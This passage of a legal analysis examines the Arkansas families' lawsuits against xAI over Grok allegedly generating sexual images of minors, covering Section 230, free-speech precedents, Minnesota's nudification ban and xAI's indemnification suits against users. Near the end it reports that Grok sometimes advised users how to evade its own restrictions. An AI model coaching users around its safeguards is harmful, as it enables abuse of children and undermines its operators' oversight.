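The California plaintiffs make an appropriation claim under that state's publicity statute, which provides for the greater of $750 or actual damages. They allege that xAI knowingly used their likenesses to advertise or sell Grok, but they cite no advertisement, which weakens the claim. Arkansas has a similar law, which its legislature extended to AI-generated likenesses in 2025, and a claim under it would face the same problem.

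The company has already tried a broader defence in Britain, where the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her. It argues that obviously fictitious AI-generated material cannot breach a person's right to privacy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026). That argument may work for a cartoonish picture of a politician, but it works poorly for a realistic image of a schoolboy, because someone who finds the file cannot tell that it is fictitious. It would fail against the federal claim, since Congress wrote section 2256(8)(C) to cover images of things that never happened.

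The remaining counts are claims for governments to bring. In June the State of Arkansas' *Complaint for Damages* (2026) accused the gaming company Roblox and the chat service Discord of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Arkansas's attorney general could try the same claims against xAI. A private plaintiff can sue under that Act only after losing money by relying on the deceptive practice, which a child in someone else's photograph has not done.

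### What the newer statutes add

Arkansas updated its criminal law in 2025 to cover AI-generated CSAM and sexual deepfakes, and prosecutors have charged the photographer under the deepfake law. These changes may also help the families sue, because an older Arkansas law lets anyone injured by conduct that would be a felony seek damages under the civil standard of proof and recover legal fees if they win. Such a claim looks straightforward against the photographer, but to win against xAI the families would have to prove that the company itself committed the felony with the required state of mind, which would reopen the dispute over what xAI knew.

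The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law since May 2025, criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, with separate offences for images of minors. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Berger Montague quotes Congresswoman Maria Salazar as saying that the law makes it illegal "to make, share, OR keep these images up", but the Act covers publishing and threatening to publish, not making. It gives victims no right to sue. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, which began only on 19 May 2026, after the alleged events in Bentonville. The Act would become relevant if the boy's images turned up on X and the company ignored a request to remove them.

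The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes sexual deepfakes of them with intent to share, or who knowingly shares them. They could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if there is a link to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but the House has not, so nobody can sue under it yet. Even if it becomes law, it would probably not cover images made before it took effect, and a child who can sue under Section 2255 can already claim the same $150,000.

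## Do Section 230 or free speech protect xAI?

Section 230 is probably a weak defence for xAI when the claim is about an image that Grok made, though the question is largely untested in the appeals courts. A free speech defence is even weaker if the image meets the legal definition of CSAM, because the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Arkansas, has twice upheld convictions over morphed images. Free speech could matter more for images that don't meet that definition.

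### The three parts of a Section 230 defence

The key sentence of Section 230, which Reason quotes in full, forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another content provider supplied. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* breaks this into three things a defendant must show:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
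2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

xAI needs all three. It should have little trouble with the first, since the term covers services that give many users access to a server. The statute also mentions software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or reorganise and translate it, and xAI may argue that Congress therefore expected these services to transform what users give them. But none of the listed functions is making something new.

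A claim over sending an image to a user seems to treat xAI as a publisher, but a claim over Grok's design may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The court reasoned that the duty to design a safe product was separate from any duty to police users' posts. The Arkansas families can make the same argument about Grok's editing function. xAI will answer that the families really want it to block certain pictures, and that deciding which pictures to block is what publishers do.

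The third part will probably decide the matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the same image can have two providers. Even if xAI proves that the photographer was responsible for an image, it must also show that xAI itself was not responsible, even in part.

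### Who supplied the illegal part?

In its July suit against the South Carolina user, xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. This argument has a reasonable legal basis, since courts have long protected features that work the same way whatever the user's purpose. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), for example, the Ninth Circuit protected group recommendations and notifications. National Law Review's *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* extends the reasoning to generative AI, on the grounds that the output depends on what the user types and the tool works the same way for lawful and unlawful requests.

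Ashley St. Clair, who is suing xAI in New York over sexual images of herself, argues the opposite. Her lawyers write that what Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation", The Verge reports.

Courts usually resolve such disputes with the "material contribution" test, which the Ninth Circuit set out in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A service loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but not if it merely helps someone post it. One of the court's examples fits the Arkansas cases well. A website that corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, but one that deletes the word "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

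The families allege that Grok altered a photograph, much as the website in the example altered a sentence. xAI can respond that the website's operator chose to delete the word, whereas Grok's user asked for the change. That difference makes the user responsible, but it doesn't obviously make xAI less responsible.

The families' strongest argument comes from the definition of CSAM, which covers visual depictions. In a typical morphing case, the user supplies a lawful photograph and a typed instruction. The instruction may be vile, but it is text, so neither item is CSAM. The CSAM is first created on xAI's servers, so it is hard to see how another person "provided" it.

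xAI could still argue that Grok only recombines material that other people supplied, in the upload or in the training data. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites an answer from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words and patterns the speaker has met before, and nobody thinks this excuses a libel.

Chris Cox, one of the two congressmen who wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't protect AI output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. His opinion carries limited weight because judges interpret the words Congress passed, and some lawyers expect them to disagree with him. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Fortune (2025) that judges would keep extending the protection as far as they could. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to deny AI companies that protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

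### The first rulings on generative AI

In the most useful ruling so far, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California refused on 24 March 2026 to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* under Section 230. Investors alleged that swindlers had used Meta's advertising software to produce dozens of fraudulent Facebook and Instagram ads for a worthless Chinese stock. One tool, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write text and alter images.

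The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Seeborg's reasoning. Meta called its tools neutral, much as xAI does. Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an ad about 10% weekly returns and received sales language the journalist had not typed. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

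xAI can distinguish the case. Meta's tool volunteered false statements that nobody had requested, whereas the Bentonville photographer allegedly worked hard to get exactly what he wanted. A judge could reasonably think that a company contributes less when the user specifies the illegality. Still, even a very specific instruction leaves Grok to invent nearly everything that makes the picture illegal.

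Seeborg reached the opposite result the same day in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs were people whose likenesses the swindlers had used to fake endorsements. They complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the fraudulent ads, and Section 230 barred their claims. The two rulings suggest that the Arkansas families should sue over what Grok made, not how X circulated it.

Meta also said it didn't know what was in the ads because software had reviewed them. Seeborg found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to let software review them. If other judges agree, xAI will find it harder to argue that it knew nothing about an image because no employee had looked at it. But Seeborg stressed that the ads were absurd on their face, and *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) criticises him for dealing so briefly with the question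 of when a machine "knows" something.

*Bouck* is a weak precedent. A California trial judge's decision doesn't bind courts in Arkansas, and it came at the dismissal stage. In June, Seeborg dismissed the case on another ground. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the ads, the investors were in effect alleging securities fraud, and a federal statute bars that kind of suit under state law. Goldman calls this a "switcheroo" because the argument that overcomes the Section 230 defense also defeats the claim.

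The Arkansas families face a milder version of the same problem. Their federal exploitation claims require knowledge, and the more the families stress that Grok composed the image automatically, the easier it is for xAI to say that no human there knew about it. The design claim doesn't have this problem because it doesn't require knowledge.

Other decisions point in the same direction as *Bouck*. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company that assembled dossiers on people for sale. The judge held it partly responsible for creating the dossiers. Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least at the dismissal stage (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

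### What binds a judge in Arkansas

The Eighth Circuit has said much less about Section 230 than the Ninth. Its main decision is *Johnson v. Arden* (2010), in which cat breeders sued over defamatory comments on a complaints website. The court protected the site's hosting company because it had not written the comments. In *East Coast Test Prep v. Allnurses.com* (2020), the court again ruled for a website whose users had posted the offending remarks.

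Both decisions favour the defendant, and a judge in Arkansas would start from the position that the immunity is broad. But neither case involved software that makes content. In *Johnson*, the court also noted that there was no evidence that the host had designed its site as a portal for defamation or done anything to induce it. A family could cite that remark to argue that the marketing of "spicy mode" is relevant. The remark didn't decide the case, though, and promoting sexual images of adults differs from inducing users to make sexual images of children.

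X Corp. has a stronger Section 230 defense than xAI. If someone posted a Grok-generated image on X, X Corp. can argue that another provider, either the user or xAI, supplied it. To overcome this defense, the families would have to show that X Corp. itself helped make the images, perhaps by building Grok into X.

### The exceptions

Section 230 does not impair the enforcement of federal criminal law, and it specifically names chapter 110 of the criminal code, on the sexual exploitation of children. That chapter contains both Section 2255, which lets victims sue, and the offences on which such a claim depends. On a quick reading, the exception therefore seems to allow the families' claims.

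Most courts have read the exception more narrowly. In *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal judge in Texas held that it covers criminal prosecutions but not private lawsuits, even those over CSAM. The First Circuit made the same distinction in *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Backpage.com* (2016), a trafficking case. The word "enforcement" supports this interpretation, since people normally speak of the government enforcing a criminal statute. The families can answer that the chapter Congress named in the exception also contains the civil remedy. An Arkansas judge could accept that argument, but doing so would go against most existing decisions.

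Congress responded to the Backpage litigation in 2018 by adding an exception to Section 230 for some civil trafficking claims. It allows a suit under Section 1595 if the conduct underlying the claim violates Section 1591, the criminal trafficking statute. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the defendant's own conduct must amount to that crime. A website that merely ignored traffickers among its users was still immune.

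This removes most of the trafficking claim's advantage for the families, which is its lower standard of knowledge. If Section 230 applies and an Arkansas judge follows *Reddit*, they would need to prove that xAI knowingly took part in trafficking, which nothing public suggests. The 2018 amendment also hurts them indirectly, because it shows that Congress knew how to exempt a civil claim and did not exempt claims under Section 2255.

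A third exception covers intellectual property law. Courts disagree about whether it includes state publicity rights, so Section 230 might not block a claim under the Arkansas publicity statute, but that claim has other problems.

### *Doe v. X Corp.*

The Ninth Circuit's decision of 1 August 2025 shows how a court can find a platform protected against some parts of a case but not others. Two boys had sent sexual images of themselves to someone who deceived and then blackmailed them. A video later appeared on Twitter (now X). They alleged that when one of them complained, Twitter found no violation of its rules, and that it removed the video only after a federal agent intervened.

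Two theories survived. One was that Twitter had failed to report the video promptly to NCMEC once it actually knew about it. A company can send a report without changing or removing users' posts, so the duty to report doesn't treat it as a publisher. The other was that Twitter's badly designed reporting tools made it too hard to flag CSAM, which Twitter could also have fixed without changing or removing posts.

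The court rejected the theory that Twitter's search and other features helped CSAM spread, because the remedy would have required Twitter to police what other people posted.

The boys asked the Supreme Court to revive the claims they had lost. Seventeen states, NCMEC and Senator Hawley filed briefs. The justices denied the petition on 18 May 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026) docket. The denial, which is not a ruling on who was right, leaves the Ninth Circuit's decision in force on the west coast and the issue open in Arkansas.

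The two surviving theories don't help the Arkansas families much. xAI did report the photographer, and a child who didn't know about the images had no use for a reporting tool. A legal distinction between hosting CSAM and generating it would help the families more. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to discuss that distinction, because everyone agreed that a user had posted the video and that Twitter had not made it. If Section 230 protects only the host, most of the claims that failed against Twitter could still succeed against xAI.

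### Does the First Amendment protect morphed images?

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, mainly because making it involves abusing a child. That reasoning doesn't apply to images made without abusing a child, so in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court struck down a ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show minors, including computer-generated ones.

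The ruling did not cover morphed images because nobody had challenged that part of the statute. But the Court remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are in that sense closer to the material in *Ferber*.

In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over an image in which someone had put a well-known boy's face on a picture of another boy's naked body. The court reasoned that the image was a lasting record that seemed to show an identifiable child in a sexual pose, and that it victimised that child each time someone displayed it. The judges added that the ban on morphed images might violate the First Amendment in some other case.

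*United States v. Anderson* (2014) involved conduct closer to what Grok allegedly did. The defendant put his young half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. No child had taken part in a sexual act, so the court did not treat the image as automatically unprotected. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The court upheld the law because protecting a real child from the humiliation of such an image was a compelling interest, and it could find no less restrictive way to do so.

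*Anderson* is the better guide for the Arkansas cases, because Grok generates the body and no second child is involved. *Anderson* leaves xAI slightly more room for a First Amendment defence than xAI would have in some other circuits, such as the Fifth, which held in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) that morphed images of children are unprotected. But the offence in *Anderson* was distributing an altered image of an identifiable minor, under the same provision the California plaintiffs rely on in their first count.

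xAI could try to limit *Anderson* to images that reach the victim or the public. If the photographer kept everything on his own devices, the company would say, the child suffered much less than a girl who opened a message and found the picture. The Sixth Circuit's *Boland* decision is an answer of sorts, since it treated the existence of the image as an injury, and the judges rejected Boland's free speech defence as well. A court might still find the interest weaker when only one person has seen the file.

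Free speech is a more serious obstacle to claims over images that don't meet the definition of CSAM, such as a picture of a 16-year-old in a swimsuit he never wore. Neither *Bach* nor *Anderson* covers such images. If his lawyers base an outrage or design claim on them, xAI can argue that the state may not impose damages for lawful expression without a very good reason.

### Is a chatbot's output speech at all?

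*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a Florida case about a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, saying she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. But she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, so the First Amendment defence remained available later in the case.

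In the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, the mother's lawyer called the ruling "historic", and the centre emphasised that AI systems can be products. Conway did allow the product claims, but only insofar as they arose from the app's design rather than from the ideas it expressed.

Section 230 played no part in the decision because the company had not raised it in its motion. *Garcia* therefore did not decide whether Section 230 covers AI, although people sometimes cite it as authority that it doesn't. An appeals court will not review the decision, because the parties agreed in early 2026 to settle.

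Conway's distinction suggests how the Arkansas families could frame a design claim. A missing check on uploaded photographs is a feature of the software, so a claim based on it doesn't require a judge to disapprove of any idea.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban

The Eighth Circuit may soon address these questions in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on letting people use AI to "nudify" a real person. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the ban covers altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show, if the person is identifiable and the result is so realistic that a reasonable viewer would believe it. The law exempts editing that depends on substantial human skill, such as Photoshop work. Companies face a civil penalty of up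 to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports.

Most of the dates below come from AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that follows the docket.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Minnesota's governor signs the law |
| 27 July | xAI sues the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison |
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refuses a temporary restraining order |
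| 1 August | The law takes effect |
| 4 September | Frank refuses a preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals |
| 9 September | MLex reports that Frank has also refused an injunction for the length of the appeal |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit grants that injunction |

xAI doesn't dispute that the state may stop people from distributing fake nudes of others without consent. It objects that the law goes much further. According to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, the company complains that the ban covers images to which the person consented, defines "intimate part" so broadly that it includes body parts people routinely show in public, and has no safe harbour for a company that tries in good faith to prevent abuse. xAI gives the example of a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman.

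Ellison replies that satire is safe because nobody would believe it, but this is a weak answer for a tool whose selling point is realism. Ellison also replies that anyone who wants a nude picture of a consenting adult can take a photograph, which doesn't address the objection that the state is restricting a lawful picture because of how someone made it.

Some people who dislike xAI agree with it on the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) says Minnesota legislators ignored their own Supreme Court's guidance on how to write an intimate-image statute that would survive a legal challenge. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the US Justice Department has also filed in support of the company. Victims, including Molly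 Kelley in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, answer that the narrower laws xAI prefers deal with sharing, while the harm begins when someone makes the image.

Frank decided none of these issues on 4 September. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that the judge left the First Amendment question open and ruled only that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm. The company had waited almost three months to sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Frank's finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

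The Eighth Circuit's order of 2 October was one sentence long, and the judges gave no reasons. In its appeal, xAI had denied delaying and said that Grok Imagine had "rigorous protections" against such images, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. A party seeking to block a state law must normally show that it is likely to win, so the judges may well have thought xAI had a good case. They may also just have wanted to keep things as they were. The appeal was apparently still undecided in early December.

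### What the Minnesota case could mean for Arkansas

xAI told the Minnesota court that Grok Imagine's output consists of images "that users create". This fits its neutral-tool argument, but Ellison used it against the company. If users create the images, the free speech rights belong to them, and xAI can hardly speak for people who want to nudify others when its own rules forbid it. xAI's answer is that a challenge to an overbroad law can rest on other people's rights. The alternative would be to claim the images as its own expression, and that would badly damage a Section 230 defence.

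AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's suit, which may suggest that xAI doubts Section 230 covers Grok's images. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws, so a company sure of its protection had an obvious reason to invoke it. X Corp. invoked it in 2025 when it challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. But xAI's lawyers may have left it out for tactical reasons, such as avoiding a bad ruling that every later plaintiff could cite.

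xAI has also given the Arkansas families some useful evidence. In a declaration to the court, it described nudification as part of an image-editing feature that it can selectively switch off, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the company said it would suspend features for users in the state. A plaintiff with a design claim has to show that a safer product was possible, and here xAI says it can build one. It would probably reply that the switch also blocks many lawful edits.

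xAI could reuse its Minnesota objection to liability that doesn't depend on what a company knew in Arkansas. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they had not read, because cautious sellers would have stopped selling lawful books too. A design defect claim doesn't require proof of knowledge either, and xAI could argue that such claims would push companies to make image generators refuse any doubtful request. That argument has some force for sexual images of adults, but much less for sexual edits of children's photographs, because a rule against those would block hardly any lawful expression.

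The appeal's effect in Arkansas depends on the Eighth Circuit's reasoning. A ruling about xAI's delay would change nothing there. If the court strikes the law down because it covers consenting adults, *Anderson* will still govern morphed images of children. But if the court decides whether an image generator is a tool or a form of speech, the Arkansas courts will have to follow that decision, which would affect the families' design claim first.

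## Can xAI make the user pay?

If the criminal allegations against Russell Bloodworth are true, xAI should have little trouble proving that he broke his contract with it. Making him cover the cost of the families' lawsuits is much harder. xAI's terms of service specify Texas law, which is strict about contracts that make one side pay for the other's negligence, and few individuals could afford to pay. Even if xAI won completely against Bloodworth, the children could still pursue their claims against xAI.

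### The suits against Bloodworth and Harwood

PetaPixel reports that xAI, in its August complaint, accuses Bloodworth of breaching the terms that Grok users accept. xAI wants a judge to make him pay its legal expenses in the families' suits and in any future suits over his alleged conduct, and to permanently bar him from creating another account. PetaPixel does not name the court, but Texas seems most likely because xAI filed its other known suits against users there.

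Breach is the easiest part of xAI's claim to prove. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from 10 April, forbid sexualising children, violating a person's privacy and interfering with Grok's safety systems. They also ban anyone xAI has previously removed, so Bloodworth probably already has no right to a new account. A court order against opening one would let a judge punish him for contempt if he did.

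xAI had sued another user a month earlier. Terry Harwood is a South Carolina man whom police arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the 12-page complaint as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over what its own system produced.

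| | xAI v. Harwood | xAI v. Bloodworth |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14 July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Court | Northern District of Texas, Wichita Falls | Not named in press coverage |
| Alleged conduct | Several accounts; misleading prompts; explicit images of adults and minors | Four accounts; "adversarial" prompts; explicit images of real people, including minors |
| Had alleged victims sued xAI? | No sign of it in July | Yes |
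| What xAI wants | A declaration of breach, damages, repayment of the cost of any victims' suits, a permanent ban | Repayment of the cost of present and future suits, a permanent ban |
| Rulings reported by early December | None | None |

The Harwood case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. xAI has since filed at least one more case, making the same demand of a Pennsylvania man on 10 September, again in a Texas federal court, according to Brewer (2026) in *SpaceXAI Says Alleged Grok Child Porn Maker Must Indemnify It*.

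Either man may choose not to respond, since someone facing criminal charges has good reason to say nothing in a civil case. xAI could then ask for a default judgment, and the judge might never hear a serious argument against xAI's contract. A default judgment would therefore give other courts little guidance.

### How the indemnification clause works

In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses when an outsider makes a claim. Grok users agree to "defend, indemnify, and hold" xAI harmless against claims, damages and legal fees "arising from or related to your use of the Service and Output". The clause also covers xAI's parents, subsidiaries and affiliates, so it probably covers X Corp.'s costs.

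The promise to defend xAI matters most for now because it takes effect when somebody sues, while a promise to repay a judgment has no effect until there is one. xAI can therefore already claim its legal fees in the Arkansas suits. Its request about future suits is weaker, because a judge may not want to rule on lawsuits that don't exist. The whole Harwood complaint has this problem. Techdirt found it "a little unclear" what xAI hoped to get from indemnification when no victim appeared to have sued.

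It is also unclear which wording applies. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), effective from June of that year, contain the same indemnity clause as the April 2026 version. But the clause xAI quotes in the Harwood complaint is longer and expressly mentions third-party claims over privacy and "harm caused by content you generate". It may come from a version in force between those two, or from another set of terms. Bloodworth allegedly opened his accounts in March and used them until 30 April, so the contract changed partway through. xAI will have to show which version he accepted and when.

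The April version of the terms added that the user accepts liability for "User Content", which includes the pictures Grok generates. That helps xAI against the user for anything that happened after 10 April. The terms do not cover Grok inside X, which has its own contract, but xAI's allegations concern Grok accounts.

### Does the clause cover xAI's own negligence?

xAI probably cannot make the user pay, because its clause mentions neither negligence nor strict liability. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court adopted a rule that a company can pass on the cost of its own negligence only if the contract states that intention in specific terms. General words such as "any and all claims" are not enough. The court extended the rule in 1994 to strict liability, which includes design defect claims.

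In the 27 October version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the indemnity section still doesn't expressly cover negligence. The company's lawyers know how to include it, since the section limiting the company's own liability to users expressly does.

xAI might reply that it has not been negligent and only wants its legal fees. That runs into *Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates* (1994), in which the Texas Supreme Court refused defence costs under a clause that failed the same test. The court looked at what the injured person had alleged, and it did not matter whether the company turned out to be careless. If the Arkansas families allege negligence and defective design, as their lawyer's public statements suggest, xAI may be unable to recover the cost of defending those claims even if it wins them.

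Texas also requires such a clause to be conspicuous. xAI calls its clause "clear and conspicuous" in the Harwood complaint, presumably because of this requirement. The clause has its own heading, but it is in ordinary type between two sections largely in capitals.

The federal exploitation claims raise a different objection, because a family can win them only by proving that xAI acted knowingly, and courts generally won't let anyone pass on the cost of a knowing crime. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), a securities case, a federal appeals court refused to enforce an indemnity for a firm that knew about the fraud, reasoning that firms have less reason to obey the law if they can shift the penalty. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to CSAM.

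xAI's best alternative is to drop the clause and sue for ordinary breach of contract. It would argue that Bloodworth broke a promise, that the families' suits were a foreseeable result, and that its legal bills are therefore damages. Texas appeals courts disagree about when a company can recover the cost of one lawsuit as damages in another. But this route would at least avoid the question of what the indemnity clause covers.

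A user could also argue that the contract is too one-sided to enforce. xAI limits its liability to a user to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater, but the user's promise to indemnify xAI has no limit. The October terms exempt European consumers from the indemnity section. However, Texas judges rarely release people from bad bargains, and a man who had used Grok to abuse children would get little sympathy.

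### Could an individual pay, and why sue if not?

If each of the four Arkansas suits cost $500,000 to defend, the total would be $2 million before any damages, and a complicated federal case can cost much more. There is no public evidence that a local portrait photographer who is also paying for a criminal defence has that kind of money. Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate crimes.

The families may also want whatever Bloodworth has. They could sue him directly, and a criminal court could order him to pay restitution if it convicts him. If xAI won a judgment against him, one of the world's best-funded AI companies could therefore be competing with the children for his house and savings.

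So xAI probably isn't suing for the money. Techdirt suspects that the company wants to present itself as taking a stand. According to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company* (2026), xAI has already cited its suits against users as evidence that it enforces its rules. It did so in its challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, which it filed 13 days after suing Harwood. The suits may also deter some users, although someone who isn't deterred by prison seems unlikely to be deterred by legal fees.

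Suing Bloodworth also has a drawback for xAI. A child suing the company has to prove that Grok made the images. xAI has now alleged in a signed court filing that Bloodworth uploaded photographs of minors and that Grok generated sexually explicit images from them. The families can probably use that filing as evidence, though xAI could still dispute that a particular image came from Grok.

### Why the children's claims would survive

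The children in the photographs did not agree to Bloodworth's contract with xAI, so it cannot take away their right to sue. If a jury orders xAI to pay a child, xAI has to pay whether or not it can recover the money from Bloodworth.

A ruling against Bloodworth also would not establish that xAI behaved properly. The judge in that case could find that he broke the terms without considering whether Grok's filters were adequate. The families are not parties to that case, so they could still try to prove that xAI was at fault.

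### How Arkansas divides fault

xAI can reduce what it owes a child without collecting anything from Bloodworth. Since 2003, each defendant in an Arkansas personal injury case has normally owed only its own percentage of the damages. Before that, a plaintiff could often collect the whole sum from whichever wrongdoer had money.

The jury can assign a percentage of the fault to someone nobody has sued. The Arkansas Supreme Court struck down the legislature's original procedure for this in *Johnson v. Rockwell Automation* (2009) because the constitution leaves court procedure to the judges. The legislature and the court have since restored the practice. The defendant has to identify the person and explain what they did wrong, and the jury then divides the fault among everyone it finds responsible.

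This matters in the fourth suit because Potts Law Firm named only the companies as defendants. If Bloodworth or somebody else altered the boy's photographs, xAI will want that person listed on the verdict form and assigned as high a percentage of the fault as possible.

It is less clear whether a jury may compare carelessness with a deliberate crime. Arkansas defines fault broadly, as conduct or a breach of legal duty that causes the damage, and a crime seems to fit. But the families can argue that it makes no sense to reduce a company's share because of the crime it should have guarded against. Tennessee's highest court accepted that argument in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), where a hospital patient attacked a nurse, who sued the patient's psychiatrist for negligence. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommends a similar rule. Arkansas judges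 don't have to follow the Tennessee decision or the institute's recommendation.

xAI also has to be careful about consistency. To defeat the negligence claim, it may argue that emotional distress without a physical injury isn't enough. To divide the damages, it has to say that the child's case is one for "personal injury". The phrase may well mean different things in the two rules, but the families' lawyers will point out the tension.

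State fault-sharing rules do not govern the federal claims, and Section 2255 doesn't mention percentages of fault. xAI could cite *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a man who possessed a victim's images owed her only an amount that reflected his part in her losses. But that case is a poor comparison for a company that allegedly generated the image, because it concerned criminal restitution for images that thousands of other people had also viewed.

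### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a jury awards one child $2 million on a state-law claim and assigns 70% of the fault to the user and 30% to xAI. A real jury could divide the fault in almost any way.

| Situation | xAI pays | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has sued the user, and the court divides the fault | $600,000 | The child would have to sue the user for more |
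| The user is also a defendant but cannot pay | Up to $800,000 | The user owes it, but the child may never collect |
| The court refuses to reduce xAI's share because of a deliberate crime | $2 million | Nothing remains |
| The child wins only the federal claim and chooses the fixed sum | $150,000 | There is nothing to divide |

The second row reflects an Arkansas provision for cases where one defendant can't pay. It lets a judge add up to 10 percentage points to the share of another defendant who has between 10% and 50% of the fault. The provision applies only among defendants, so the families have a reason to sue the user even if he has no money.

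The table also shows why fault-sharing and indemnification don't work well together for xAI. In the first row, xAI pays $600,000 for its own fault, which the Texas rule stops it from passing on without explicit wording. In the third row, xAI also pays the user's share and would have a much better argument for recovering $1.4 million, but the user probably doesn't have the money.

### Who should bear the cost?

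If the allegations are true, the user's responsibility is hard to dispute, because he chose the photographs, knew they showed children, and kept trying until he got what he wanted. The company said in November that such people worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Techdirt's writer is scathing about xAI's suit against Harwood but has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do. Otherwise, companies might restrict much lawful use to avoid liability for a few criminals.

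The case for making the company pay depends less on blame. xAI can change Grok once and affect every user, while a lawsuit against one man affects mainly him. xAI also earns money from the service and can compensate a child. Dan Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, goes further, accusing the company of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". According to IBTimes UK, Virginia's investigators reported that Grok sometimes advised users how to evade its own restrictions. If Grok also did so in the spring, xAI would find it much harder to blame everything on the user's ingenuity.

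xAI's records help both sides. The company can connect an image to an account and report the person behind it, which is a reason to be careful about rules that would punish a company for looking. But a company that can reconstruct four accounts and a month of uploads for a lawsuit could perhaps have noticed the pattern sooner.

The user and xAI can both be held responsible, and Arkansas's fault percentages exist for such cases. A jury could reasonably assign most of the fault to the user and still find that xAI owes the child a substantial sum.

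## Which court will hear the case, when, and alongside which other suits?

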